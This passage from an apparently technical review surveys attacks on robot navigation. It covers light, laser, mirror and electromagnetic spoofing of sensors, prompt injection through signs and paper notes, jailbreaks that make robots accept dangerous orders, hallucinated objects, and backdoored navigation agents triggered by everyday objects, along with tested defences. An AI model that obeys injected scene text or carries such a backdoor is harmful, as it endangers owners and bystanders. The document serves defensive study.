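When SPOC looked for objects or visited rooms, most of the extra damage came from the flicker itself rather than its timing. Timing mattered most when FLaRe fetched objects. The attack also relies on frequent flicker, which anyone at home would notice. Allowing at most three switches per trip cut the attack's success rate on SPOC's object search from 96% to 65%.

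SPOC's 100% for fetching is less impressive than it looks because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as eight trips that succeeded in normal light. A failed grasp also counts as a failure, even if the robot reached the object.

Chance may also inflate the static results, as it may have in AdvNav's tests of MapGPT. The paper's rates for SPOC's object search don't all fit the same number of successes in normal light. They fit totals ranging from 99 to 106 out of 200, so the agent apparently doesn't always repeat its choices. The attack's search stops at the agent's first failure, whatever caused it. If every attempt failed independently at the 23% rate for one random brightness, four attempts would make 65% of trips fail, more than the 60% that the attack's search achieved. Attempts at the same trip are not fully independent, so the actual figure would be lower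 than 65%.

### How realistic the lighting attack is

Like AdvNav, this black-box attack requires access that a person in a real house would lack. The static search replays the same trip from the same starting point, and both stages depend on knowing where the goal is. The switching rule also depends on knowing what the agent would do next under light that the attacker hasn't turned on yet. A simulator can render the same view under both lighting conditions and give the model both versions. In a house, the attacker would need a copy of the agent and an accurate model of the rooms to predict the agent's response.

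The experiment also changes a single light that affects the whole scene, whereas real rooms have several lamps and daylight from windows. A real camera adjusts its exposure, which compensates for some steady changes, but a sudden change can still spoil a few frames before the camera adapts.

The column for one random brightness therefore comes closest to what a person with a dimmer could do without preparation. Excluding fetching, 12–24% of the trips that had succeeded before failed in this condition, though an unknown share of those failures is due to chance. The larger figures, like AdvNav's, are more useful to developers as a stress test.

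### Lasers on signs and stripes in images

A laser can change the appearance of one object instead of a whole room. In *Embodied Laser Attack*, the attack on traffic signs described earlier, Sun, Huang and Wei use a roadside camera to watch the car. A small network estimates how the sign looks from the car, and the attacker's program uses this estimate to choose a beam for that moment. The beam causes the sign to be mislabeled, and a car that relies on the label may fail to stop or may drive at the wrong speed.

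The attack caused three image classifiers that the program had not trained against to misread signs in 16–73% of frames, depending on the sign and the classifier. It most often made a 30 sign look like a 70 sign. In tests closer to real driving, one person held a stop sign while another walked forward with a camera, and the attack succeeded in 44–68% of frames. No vehicle responded to the wrong labels. An indoor robot that reads room numbers could make a similar mistake, but the study doesn't test one.

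An attacker can shine light directly into a camera's lens to exploit the way it records images. Many cameras use a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If the light changes during the readout, some rows come out brighter than others and stripes appear. The 2024 review *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this weakness to sensor design and mentions randomising the readout as a defence.

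Electromagnetic interference can produce stripes without any light. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, explain that the cable behind an image sensor can act as an antenna. Interference changes some of the bits travelling through it, and the electronics discard any row that contains an error. Later rows move up to fill the gap. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter in a pattern that alternates between rows, so the software assigns the wrong colours to the shifted rows and a coloured strip appears across the image.

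The researchers photographed a road 94 times with interference and 94 times without it. They scored three object detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects missed, falsely detected and badly placed objects. After they adapted the detectors to the scene, interference lowered YOLOv8's score from 68.0 to 31.1 and Faster R-CNN's from 67.6 to 50.5, but Co-DETR's only from 90.3 to 88.4. YOLOv8 missed 92 objects because of the interference and detected 34 trucks that weren't there.

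On a modular robot, a missed object is never added to the map, and a falsely detected one may send the robot to the wrong place. The experiment didn't include navigation, and the equipment was right beside the camera's cable. Someone who can place a device there may have easier ways to interfere with a robot. Researchers have begun to propose defences, such as the one in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026). The electronics already detect the damaged rows, so the camera could also give the robot a useful warning by reporting how many it discarded.

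### False obstacles in a stereo camera

A stereo camera works out distance from how far a point shifts between its two views. The distance is

z = f × b / (x_left − x_right)

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses, and x_left and x_right are the point's horizontal positions in the two images. With f = 700 pixels and b = 0.12 m, a shift of 10 pixels means a distance of 8.4 m, and a shift of 100 pixels means 0.84 m. If the software pairs two points that don't belong together, the distance can therefore be wrong by several metres.

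*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used two light sources to cause false matches between a stereo camera's two images. Each light looks brighter in a different image, and the software pairs them as if they were one object. Reflections inside the lenses can also produce false matches. The attack created false obstacles on two commercial stereo cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense D415, without access to their images or software. It worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day.

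The researchers also attacked a commercial drone in flight, which stopped suddenly or drifted away. The drone's obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot, so it reacts to a false obstacle even when the pilot steers it forward. Many ground robots use the same kind of camera, and a robot that relies on its readings could also stop or take a detour. The robot in Tsai's glare trials similarly stopped for false obstacles. The attacker has to keep both lights on target as the robot moves, which is harder in a house, where the robot soon turns a corner.

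### How a laser scan gives a position

A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to surfaces in many directions and returns a cloud of points. To work out how the robot has moved, scan-matching software shifts and turns the new cloud until it fits the previous one, or a stored map, as closely as possible. In a simple version, it looks for the movement T that minimises

Σ ‖T(pᵢ) − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the nearest point in the earlier one. Adding up these movements gives the robot's position.

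False points enter the same sum as real ones. Suppose 300 points on real walls fit a robot that has moved 10 cm forward since the last scan, while 100 false points stay at a constant distance from the scanner, which fits a robot that has stood still. The best fit to all 400 points is the average movement, (300 × 10 + 100 × 0)/400 = 7.5 cm, which is 2.5 cm too short. At ten scans a second, the estimated position falls another 25 cm behind the true one every second.

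If a robot's position estimate is 1 m behind its true position, the robot turns 1 m too late and misses a doorway. It also records new obstacles in the wrong places, so the error can remain in the map after the false sensor points disappear.

Some points matter more than others for estimating a robot's position. In a long, bare corridor, the side walls fix the robot's sideways position but look the same along their length. Only the door frames and the end wall show how far the robot has travelled. If an attacker hides the few points on these features or outnumbers them with false ones, the position estimate can drift along the corridor.

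### SLAMSpoof on an outdoor vehicle

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a vulnerability score for each place on a route. The score is high where the points that determine the robot's position lie close together in one direction, so a single laser can affect most of them. An operator can also use the score to find stretches where a robot needs other sensors.

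In simulation, high-scoring places produced much larger errors. The paper states that errors stayed low below a threshold score of −1,000, but in its own results for the band just below that threshold, a false wall caused an average error of 7.7 m in KISS-ICP, one of the three localisation programs tested.

The team then drove a ground vehicle with a laser scanner along an outdoor route. The attacking laser either added a false wall or produced noise that hid real surfaces. The table shows the resulting errors in estimated position.

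| Localisation program | Real points hidden | False wall added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main result, errors above 4.2 m for all three programs, applies only when the attack hides real points. False walls had worked better in the simulations, but in the physical test the laser could add points to only 8–10 of the scanner's 32 layers.

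These distances describe the estimated path, not the vehicle's actual path. The test also favored the attacker in some ways. The programs used only laser data, the attacker knew the route, and the researchers limited the scanner's range to 50 m so that the vulnerability score would vary along the course. A robot with other sensors has more information to help it detect the error.

### D-SLAMSpoof in a furnished space

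*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), by Nagata, Koide and colleagues, describes an attack designed for places such as furnished rooms, which should be harder to attack because a robot can use surfaces in every direction to locate itself. Earlier attacks added a false curved wall whose points pushed the robot's position estimate in many directions, so their effects largely cancelled out. The new attack adds a flat or L-shaped wall whose points push the same way, and it moves the wall nearer and farther to keep producing errors. If the wall moves too far between scans, the software rejects its points as mismatches, so the strongest attack stays just within that limit.

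In simulations on a university campus, the team counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. The stationary curved wall succeeded in 22.8% of trials and the new attack in 87.2%. In a physical test indoors, with a sensor rig like that of a small mobile robot, the new attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs with each of three programs.

The indoor result is the most relevant one here. The team recorded the attacked sensor data and processed each recording 100 times with different random starting values, rather than making a separate drive for each run. The programs fail consistently on those recordings, but the result doesn't show how often the attack would work in other rooms.

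Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine the scanner with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, but this did not prevent the errors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, 2020) describes a similar weakness in software for self-driving cars that combines satellite positioning with other sensors. In tests on six recordings of real sensor data, false satellite signals could move the position estimate far enough to send a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and onto the wrong side of the road in at least 91.3%. Indoor robots rarely depend on satellite positioning, but a delivery robot that travels between buildings may.

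### Comparing sensors before combining them

The D-SLAMSpoof team's defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the scanner's account of the robot's movement with one from inertial sensors or wheel rotation. False laser points do not affect these sensors because they don't observe the surroundings. The defence calculates

D = w₁ × E_direction + w₂ × E_speed

where E_direction and E_speed measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen in advance. Suppose the wheels show a robot moving at 0.5 m/s while scan matching shows it moving backwards at 0.2 m/s. Both terms are large, and D crosses the alarm threshold.

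The robot then discards the scanner's position estimate and relies on dead reckoning, which adds measured movements to the last trusted position. When the attack ends, the scan-matching software restarts and joins its new path to the old one. To bridge the interval, it assumes the robot kept a constant velocity, which may be a poor assumption if the robot turned a corner.

In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the detector caught 97% of the errors. Switching to dead reckoning also prevented the sudden jumps in position. The team tested the defence on courses it had not used to set the weights, but acknowledges that good weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown. This limitation matters for a household robot that goes wherever its owner sends it.

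Dead reckoning can cover only a short attack. If an inertial sensor has a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s², the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t², or 10 cm after 2 seconds and 2.5 m after 10. Wheel measurements drift more slowly on a hard floor, but they become inaccurate when a wheel slips on a rug. A robot should therefore slow down when the alarm starts and stop if it continues. However, an attacker who shifts the estimate gradually might keep D below the threshold.

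Some newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a signature, which makes it much harder for another laser to add points where the attacker wants them. These measures don't protect against mirrors, because a mirror returns the scanner's own light. If a pulse travels 2 m to a mirror and another 3 m to a cabinet, the scanner records a point 5 m away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only a wall.

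In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror to make false points shift independently of the vehicle. On a car scanner with pulse signatures, the position error reached 6.03 m. The attacker has to know the route but doesn't need to know the scanner model or the software. A mirrored wardrobe door can create the same kind of false point by accident, but a stationary door doesn't produce the continual movement this attack needs.

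### What carries over from roads to rooms

Most of this evidence comes from road scenes or vehicles, and few of the tests measured how an error affected a robot's movement.

| Study | Setting | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Simulated homes | Whether the agent completed its task |
| Sun, Huang and Wei | Driving simulator and outdoor videos | Misread traffic signs |
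| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Photographs of road traffic | Missed and invented objects |
| Zhou, Yan and colleagues | Stereo cameras and a drone | False distances and the drone's movement |
| *SLAMSpoof* | Outdoor ground vehicle | Estimated position |
| *D-SLAMSpoof* | Simulated campus and indoor sensor rig | Estimated position |
| *MirrorDrift* | Simulation and a car's laser scanner | Estimated position |
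| Shen | Recorded road-vehicle data | Position errors large enough to leave the road or lane |

False points bias scan matching indoors just as they do on the road, because the calculation is the same, but the margin for error is smaller. The SLAMSpoof paper uses 0.29 m as the sideways error at which a car touches the lane line on a local road. A robot 50 cm wide has only 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, so a smaller error can make it miss the opening.

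Attackers may have fewer opportunities against indoor robots. A vehicle on a fixed route passes the same roadside spot every day, and a laser can follow it across open ground. Indoors, walls block the beam, and the robot may leave the room before a large error builds up. Many household robots also use a scanner that measures only one horizontal slice of the room, or no laser scanner at all. SLAMSpoof mentions an earlier laboratory study in which false points misled a single-slice scanner, but its own road tests and the D-SLAMSpoof trials used multi-layer scanners.

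## Threats through the language model: injected commands, jailbreaks and hallucinated scenes

Comparing sensors can expose a false wall, but it doesn't stop a robot with accurate readings from following a stranger's order. When a language model plans the route, a few written or spoken words can send the robot to the wrong place. The model can also hallucinate a doorway even when no one is attacking it.

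### How words become a movement

NavGPT is a simple example of this process. Each prompt contains the navigation rules, the user's instruction, a record of earlier steps and a description of the scene. Other software produces the description by captioning the camera images and listing the objects it detects. The language model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its reply one token at a time. The reply includes a choice of viewpoint, and a conventional program then moves the agent there.

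Suppose the owner has asked the robot to go to the kitchen, and the description mentions an open door and a notice asking robots to wait in the hall. The model gives each possible move a probability

p(move | rules, instruction, scene, history)

that depends on all the text at once. The prompt can label its parts, and developers train models to give the user's words priority, but this is a learned tendency and it can fail. If the notice makes waiting more probable than going through the door, the robot waits.

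The record of earlier steps can prolong the effect. If the model mentions the notice at step 5 of a 55-step trip, the words can appear in 50 later prompts, even after the notice has left the camera's view. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes a similar problem in a household robot, where writing in the scene causes the image model to mislabel an object. The robot saves the wrong label in a lasting 3D map and uses it in later plans.

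A vision-language-action model doesn't need a written description, but it is also sensitive to prompt injection. Li, Yin and colleagues explain that such a model feeds image features and the instruction into one language model as a single series of tokens. It therefore inherits that language model's faults.

### Wrong source, forbidden request or invented scene

In prompt injection, the model treats text from an unauthorised source as an instruction. The instruction may be harmless in itself, such as an order to wait in the hall, which the robot's owner might also give. In a jailbreak, the request is forbidden, and the person asking may be the robot's user. A hallucination can occur without an attacker, because the model invents the object or route.

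| Fault | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A robot obeys a notice that a stranger has taped up | Who gave the order |
| Jailbreak | A user persuades a robot to drive into someone | What the order would do |
| Hallucination | A robot plans a route past a bookcase that isn't there | Whether the plan matches the room |

One attack can combine two of these faults, for example when a stranger's sign contains a request that the model should refuse from anyone. All three can occur in a model that nobody has tampered with, unlike behaviour that an attacker plants in training.

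### PINA: injected text on an indoor agent and a drone

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, January 2026) tested prompt injection on two navigation agents. The attacker aims to keep the agent from reaching its destination or to make its route worse. The attacker can add text to the agent's input but can't see the model's parameters or change the low-level controls. The attacker also needs a simulated agent with similar structure, inputs and behaviour to try out text beforehand.

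The indoor agent was NavGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). The outdoor agent planned flights for a drone. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Attack success rate | SPL, no attack | SPL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | 75 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | 75 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Drone agent | 100 | 60 | 1 |

The paper's main result, an attack success rate of 87.5%, is the average of 75% for the indoor agent and 100% for the drone. It is not an estimate of how often an attack would work on another agent.

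An attack counts as successful if it makes the mission fail, which the paper defines as a change in SPL of more than five standard deviations. For the drone, which always succeeded without an attack, any deviation counted as complete failure. That rule is strict, but the drop in SPL from 60% to 1% shows that most of the deviations were serious.

The indoor result is harder to interpret because NavGPT navigated poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, its average navigation error rose from 8.49 m to 8.76 m under attack. The attack mostly removed the agent's few efficient successes. With GPT-4, the error rose more, from 7.07 m to 9.51 m. The best models that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 navigate much better, and PINA doesn't show how the attack would affect them.

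The crude attack of inserting an unrelated order worked in 25% of cases with GPT-3.5 and in none with GPT-4, the better model. A combination of known techniques worked in 50% of cases with each model. These percentages would all be consistent with a test of 16 runs, in which 75% would be 12 runs.

Liu, He and colleagues tested a defence that puts a reminder of the original goal before each instruction. With GPT-3.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 68.8%, a difference of one run if there were 16 runs. SPL recovered only from 3.6% to 5.5%. The defence is weak because the reminder is more text in the same prompt, and the model can still follow the injected text instead. NavTrust's misleading prefixes also exploit this lack of separation between trusted and injected text.

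### Signs in front of a robot car and a drone

An attacker who can't change the prompt can still place text in the camera's view. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested printed signs on two 2024 vision-language models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. The assumed attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but knows the task and the system prompt and can query the same model beforehand.

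In the physical test, a small robotic car faced a second vehicle that blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers put a sign on the second vehicle or beside the route. The table shows how often, in percent, the model decided to drive on.

| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8 | 54.3 |
| Beside the route | 92.5 | 42.1 |

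The percentages count wrong decisions, not crashes, because they come from photographs that the car's camera took in different positions and lighting. In one explanation, GPT-4o correctly identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed. A filter that only measures distances would not read the sign and could have stopped the car.

Burbano and colleagues also ran complete flights in a simulator. A drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris, and without a sign it always landed on the clear one. A sign describing the debris-covered roof as safe made it land there in 92% of runs. The sign gave false information instead of an order, so telling the model to ignore orders in the scene might not have helped. Filters that look for English words wouldn't be enough either, because signs in Chinese, Spanish and a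 mix of Spanish and English misled a driving model that used GPT-4o.

The researchers propose filters, further training and provable defences but didn't test any of them.

### Paper notes and three defences

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a robot arm's planner instead of a navigation agent. The researchers placed either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting on a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They photographed the table and asked each model where the arm should put an item, but didn't move the arm. With three layouts, three wordings of the user's order and ten repeats, this gave 5,670 trials.

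The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o (2024), 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B (2025). These rates are lower than CHAI's partly because they average over 20 notes of varying strength, while Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that worked well.

A more detailed order from the user didn't protect the models, so owners can't rely on careful wording to keep a robot on task. The notes succeeded in 21.3% of Gemini's trials when the order named only a kind of item and its basket, and in 41.2% when it spelled out the whole sorting rule. Their success rate against GPT-4o rose from 19.2% to 31.8%.

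In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning referred to the note. A second program could therefore watch the planner's reasoning and hold back any movement the planner justifies by text in the scene. The researchers found these references with a keyword search, which is fast enough to run on a robot. However, this check can only catch reasons the model writes down.

Each of the three defences that Samarakoon and colleagues tested greatly reduced the attacks:

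| Defence | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt to disregard instructions in the scene | 75–100%, depending on the model |
| Two-stage verification of the plan | 85–100% |
| Masking all text before the model sees the image | 100% |

The defences didn't harm performance on the sorting task, but that task requires no reading. A navigation robot often has to read, and if it masks all text, it can't find room 214 or read a sign saying that a lift is out of order.

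### Which signs should a robot believe?

A "turn right" sign may guide a vehicle around a roadblock, but the same sign elsewhere could send it off a cliff. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term "trust boundary confusion" for the difficulty of telling helpful signs from misleading ones. They tested how seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to both kinds. The main evaluation used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household manipulation cases. They counted a sign as followed if the model's new plan moved closer to the sign's goal than to the user's.

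The models could read the signs well, but the signs often influenced fewer than 10% of their plans. Models with better spatial perception responded more, but they were more likely to follow misleading signs than helpful ones. An average rate of obeying signs would not show this problem, because a robot can ignore a fire-door notice and still follow an arrow put up as a prank.

Six existing defences blocked too many helpful signs. Chang and colleagues therefore separated perceiving the scene from deciding what to do, and had their system assess how reliable each visual cue was before acting on it. It kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and let about 3% of the misleading ones succeed. They report that both the weaknesses and the defence carried over to a physical system.

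The defence has to judge a sign from its content and surroundings, which may not be enough, because a false notice that a corridor is closed can look exactly like a true one. A builder could limit the damage by letting signs slow or stop the robot but never give it a new destination or cancel a safety check. An attacker could still use a sign to make the robot wait, but not to send it down the stairs.

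Special signs for robots might also help. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) proposes a system with eight categories, each with its own shape, colour and pictogram style. The signs could show whether a robot may handle an object or where it should charge. A standard design would make genuine signs easier to recognise, but anyone could print a copy. Each sign would need something harder to forge to show who put it up, such as a code that the robot can check against the building's records.

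### Screening the user's orders

An authorised user can attempt a jailbreak, so even a perfect check on who gave an order doesn't prevent one. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments in which jailbreaks made a driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial four-legged robot accept dangerous orders in nearly every attempt. The paper's defence, J-DAPT, examines each order together with the camera images and blocks those it identifies as jailbreaks before they reach the planner.

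Existing detectors learn mostly from chatbot conversations, where the dangers differ from those in robot navigation. For example, an order to drive forward at full speed is harmless when given to a chatbot but dangerous when given to a robot with a person in front of it. Marchiori and colleagues found that detectors trained only on general data classified 52–58% of orders correctly in tests on driving and four-legged navigation, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On boats, they reached 73% using text alone but only 53% when they also used images.

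J-DAPT adapts the general data to the robot. It first uses CLIP, a 2021 image and text encoder, to convert the order and the camera frames into lists of numbers, and a small network relates the two. It then gives more weight to general examples that resemble the robot's ordinary data.

A further step, called CORAL, makes the general data vary in the same way as the robot's data. For a single feature, it rescales the values. If the standard deviation is 2 in the general data and 0.5 in the robot's, CORAL divides the general values by 2 and multiplies them by 0.5. With many features, it also matches how they vary together. The final classifier learns from the adapted examples. The builder needs some harmless orders from the robot's setting but no examples of robot jailbreaks.

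Across the three settings, J-DAPT stopped an average of 98.85% of attacks. In the driving test, it classified every order correctly and took about 0.08 seconds. Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025), a general model given the same task, was equally accurate but took up to 250 seconds when it examined all the frames and reasoned at length. The 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3 (2025) took about 10–17 seconds with all the frames.

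The test data make these results look stronger than they are. Language models wrote all the dangerous orders, starting from harmless ones, so the test contains none written by people who meant them. One group of these orders wasn't guaranteed to produce a harmful response, but the test still counted them all as unsafe. The data for the four-legged robot consist of 84 videos from a construction site, split evenly between training and testing. The attacker could use only text, so the results don't cover attacks that use signs in the scene.

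The test orders seem to have been unusually easy to separate. When the researchers replaced CLIP with another encoder, BLIP, the driving detector scored 0%, labelling every safe order dangerous and every dangerous order safe. They note that reversing the labels would give a perfect score. But J-DAPT assumes that the builder has no examples of robot jailbreaks, and such a builder wouldn't know to reverse the labels. The clean separation may also reflect writing style, since the safe driving questions came from an existing dataset and the dangerous ones from language models.

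Half of the test orders were dangerous, but almost none would be in a home. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector wrongly blocks 1.15% of harmless orders, the same as its average miss rate for attacks. In 1,000 orders, it would raise about 11 or 12 false alarms and one correct alarm, so an owner might switch it off. Marchiori and colleagues recommend using the detector alongside checks on the model's internal activity and output, which could allow the detector to run at a less sensitive setting.

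### Objects that exist only in the plan

A harmless order from a legitimate user can still go wrong if the model invents part of the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied this by mismatching household tasks and the objects available. The researchers gave 12 language models a task and a written list of objects, and asked for the robot's goals. The 2,574 modified prompts came from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

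The researchers changed the prompts in four ways. They mentioned an object in the task that wasn't in the scene, removed an object that the task needed, renamed objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of objects in each model's output that weren't in the VirtualHome scene. It leaves out the synonym test, which counts "bucket" as a hallucination if the object is listed as "pail".

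| Model | Original task | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |

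Every model in the table did well on ordinary tasks, so testing only those would have hidden most of the problem. Larger models also handled a stray mention of an absent object well, but when the task was impossible, most of them still made plans that relied on missing objects. The two Gemini versions show that a newer model wasn't necessarily better. Switching off Gemini 2.5 Flash's step-by-step reasoning cut its hallucination rate for unrelated scenes from 36.0% to 18.4%. More reasoning may give a model more chances to fill a gap with something plausible.

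Asking the models to correct themselves helped mainly when the feedback was specific. In unrelated scenes, Llama 3 8B mentioned 66% of the absent objects that the researchers checked for. General advice reduced this to 59%, and naming the invented objects reduced it to 25%. The correction program had a complete list of what was in the scene, which a robot's camera can't provide. In a smaller test, three models that accept images hallucinated less with both a picture and a written list than with either alone.

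A model can avoid inventing objects and still produce a bad plan. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, planned to turn on the shower instead. The study checked only the written goals, and no robot carried them out, so it measures planning errors, not the accidents they might cause.

An invented landmark can make every later turn wrong. Suppose an agent is told to pass a bookcase and take the next door on the left, into the study. If the model hallucinates the bookcase at the start of the corridor, the agent may turn into the bathroom instead. The invented bookcase also goes into the record of earlier steps, so the model may keep treating the bathroom as part of the correct route. If the family has moved the real bookcase to another room, the agent may continue to the end of the corridor looking for it, or mistake a cupboard for it.

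### Looking for something that isn't there

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on finding objects that might not be in the named room, because people often misremember where they left things. It cites a psychological study in which participants recalled an object's location incorrectly in about one of every seven attempts. Su and colleagues used a language model to rewrite existing instructions so that each named a plausible but absent object, and an object detector to check every view of the room for it. A manual check of 5% of the results found errors in fewer than 2% of that sample.

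The agent moves between fixed viewpoints and must report whether the object is there. The main test has 1,436 instructions in ten buildings that the agents hadn't seen in training, and the object is present in half the cases. The table gives results in percent. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often an agent that reached the room answered correctly.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once there |
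|---|---|---|---|
| DUET (2022) | 53.8 | 33.8 | 63 |
| NavGPT (2023) | 8.2 | 5.4 | 66 |
| MapGPT (2024) | 30.0 | 14.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 39.4 | 22.0 | 56 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 (2022) | 58.6 | 37.6 | 64 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o (2024) | 62.6 | 41.4 | 66 |

Once they had reached the room, none of these agents did much better than an agent that always gave the same answer, which would be right about half the time. Many stopped before they had seen enough. DUET learned to navigate from examples, which don't clearly show when a search is complete.

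Su and colleagues propose ROAM as a remedy. It uses a trained navigator to reach the room and then a language model to search it. The search program estimates how much open floor lies in each direction, which steers the agent towards larger unsearched areas. ROAM reports the object as found when a detector is confident enough, and as missing only after a sufficient search or when it runs out of time or places to look. It reached more rooms than DUET, but its answers there were only slightly better.

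Searching longer can also lower the paper's combined score, which multiplies success by the share of the room's objects that the agent saw and by a factor for search length. The factor compares the search length with a reference length and divides the shorter by the longer, so an agent that covers 5 m or 20 m when the reference is 10 m gets 0.5. ROAM searched more than twice as far with GPT-4o as with GPT-3.5 and was right more often, but its score was lower, at 5.6% compared with 6.1%. DUET scored 4.2%.

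An agent that can report an object missing can do so wrongly when the object is present. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 made this error, the agent had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases, had problems recognising the object in 31.0%, and controlled the search poorly in the rest. A robot could avoid many of these errors by confirming which room it is in before it reports anything missing. ROAM also ends the trip after such a report, whereas a household robot could ask its owner where else to look.

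## Backdoors and poisoned training

A backdoor works only if an attacker has planted it during training, whereas a sign put up by a stranger or a hallucinated doorway can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a yoga ball.

### One model with two modes

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's next action. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, describe a backdoored agent as two policies in one model. If T is the first step at which the trigger comes into view, the agent's policy is

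π_normal at every step before T

π_attack at step T and every later step

On a trip without the trigger, the agent behaves normally throughout. Under this definition, an agent that sees the trigger switches permanently to the attacker's task, so it continues that task after the object leaves the camera's view. Other backdoors affect only the steps at which the trigger is visible.

The same network produces both the normal and the triggered behaviour. No separate line of code switches between them, so an owner can't find the backdoor by reading the software. The trigger also needs no unusual design, whereas Yang and colleagues had to compute a special surface to stop an agent that hadn't been tampered with.

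### Why ordinary tests miss it

In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (2024), He, Chen and colleagues trained two VLN agents, HAMT and RecBert, to stop when they saw a certain yoga ball, wall painting or door. The table shows the percentage of trigger-free trips that succeeded in houses the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | Untampered | Yoga ball backdoor | Painting backdoor | Door backdoor |
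|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 65.90 | 66.18 | 65.15 | 65.93 |
| RecBert | 60.58 | 61.11 | 59.54 | 61.40 |

All six backdoored agents stopped in 100% of the tests in which they saw their trigger. On ordinary trips, their success rates were within about one percentage point of the untampered agent's.

A trigger that appears by chance during testing would barely change the result. Suppose the trigger is a yoga ball and the agent passes one in five of 1,000 test episodes. Even if the agent fails all five, its success rate falls by at most half a percentage point, while chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.5 points. Someone who downloads the model also has no untampered copy to compare it with.

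On ordinary trips, HAMT with the yoga ball backdoor stopped an average of 5.85 m from the goal, compared with 3.70 m for the untampered agent. The 5.85 m figure may be a misprint, because the agents with the painting and door backdoors stopped 3.81 m and 3.79 m away, and all three backdoored agents succeeded about equally often.

The 100% attack rates come from tests in only a few places. The yoga ball test used 52 instructions, 12 written by people and 40 reworded by ChatGPT. The dataset normally has three human instructions per route, so the test probably covered only four routes. By the same estimate, the painting and door tests would have covered nine and eight. If the four routes were independent, an attack that worked half the time would still succeed on all of them about 6% of the time. A broader test pasted a picture of the ball into scenes along routes for 99 instructions, and the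 agent stopped in 97% of cases.

He and colleagues moved the agent along the correct route until it reached the trigger, so the results don't show how often a robot would come across the object on its own. The objects were real and appeared in photographic scans of houses, but the experiments used no physical robot.

The backdoor triggered by a door must have depended on that door's appearance, because an agent that stopped at every door would have failed most ordinary trips. The attacker therefore needs either a photograph of an object in the target house or an object to bring there. The agent still stopped every time, even when the user's instruction stressed going past the yoga ball.

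### Three ways into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor at three points, which give different amounts of control.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples | Trains a model on them |
| Tampered model | The whole training process | Downloads the finished model |
| Federated learning | One or more participants' data and model updates | Combines those updates with everyone else's |

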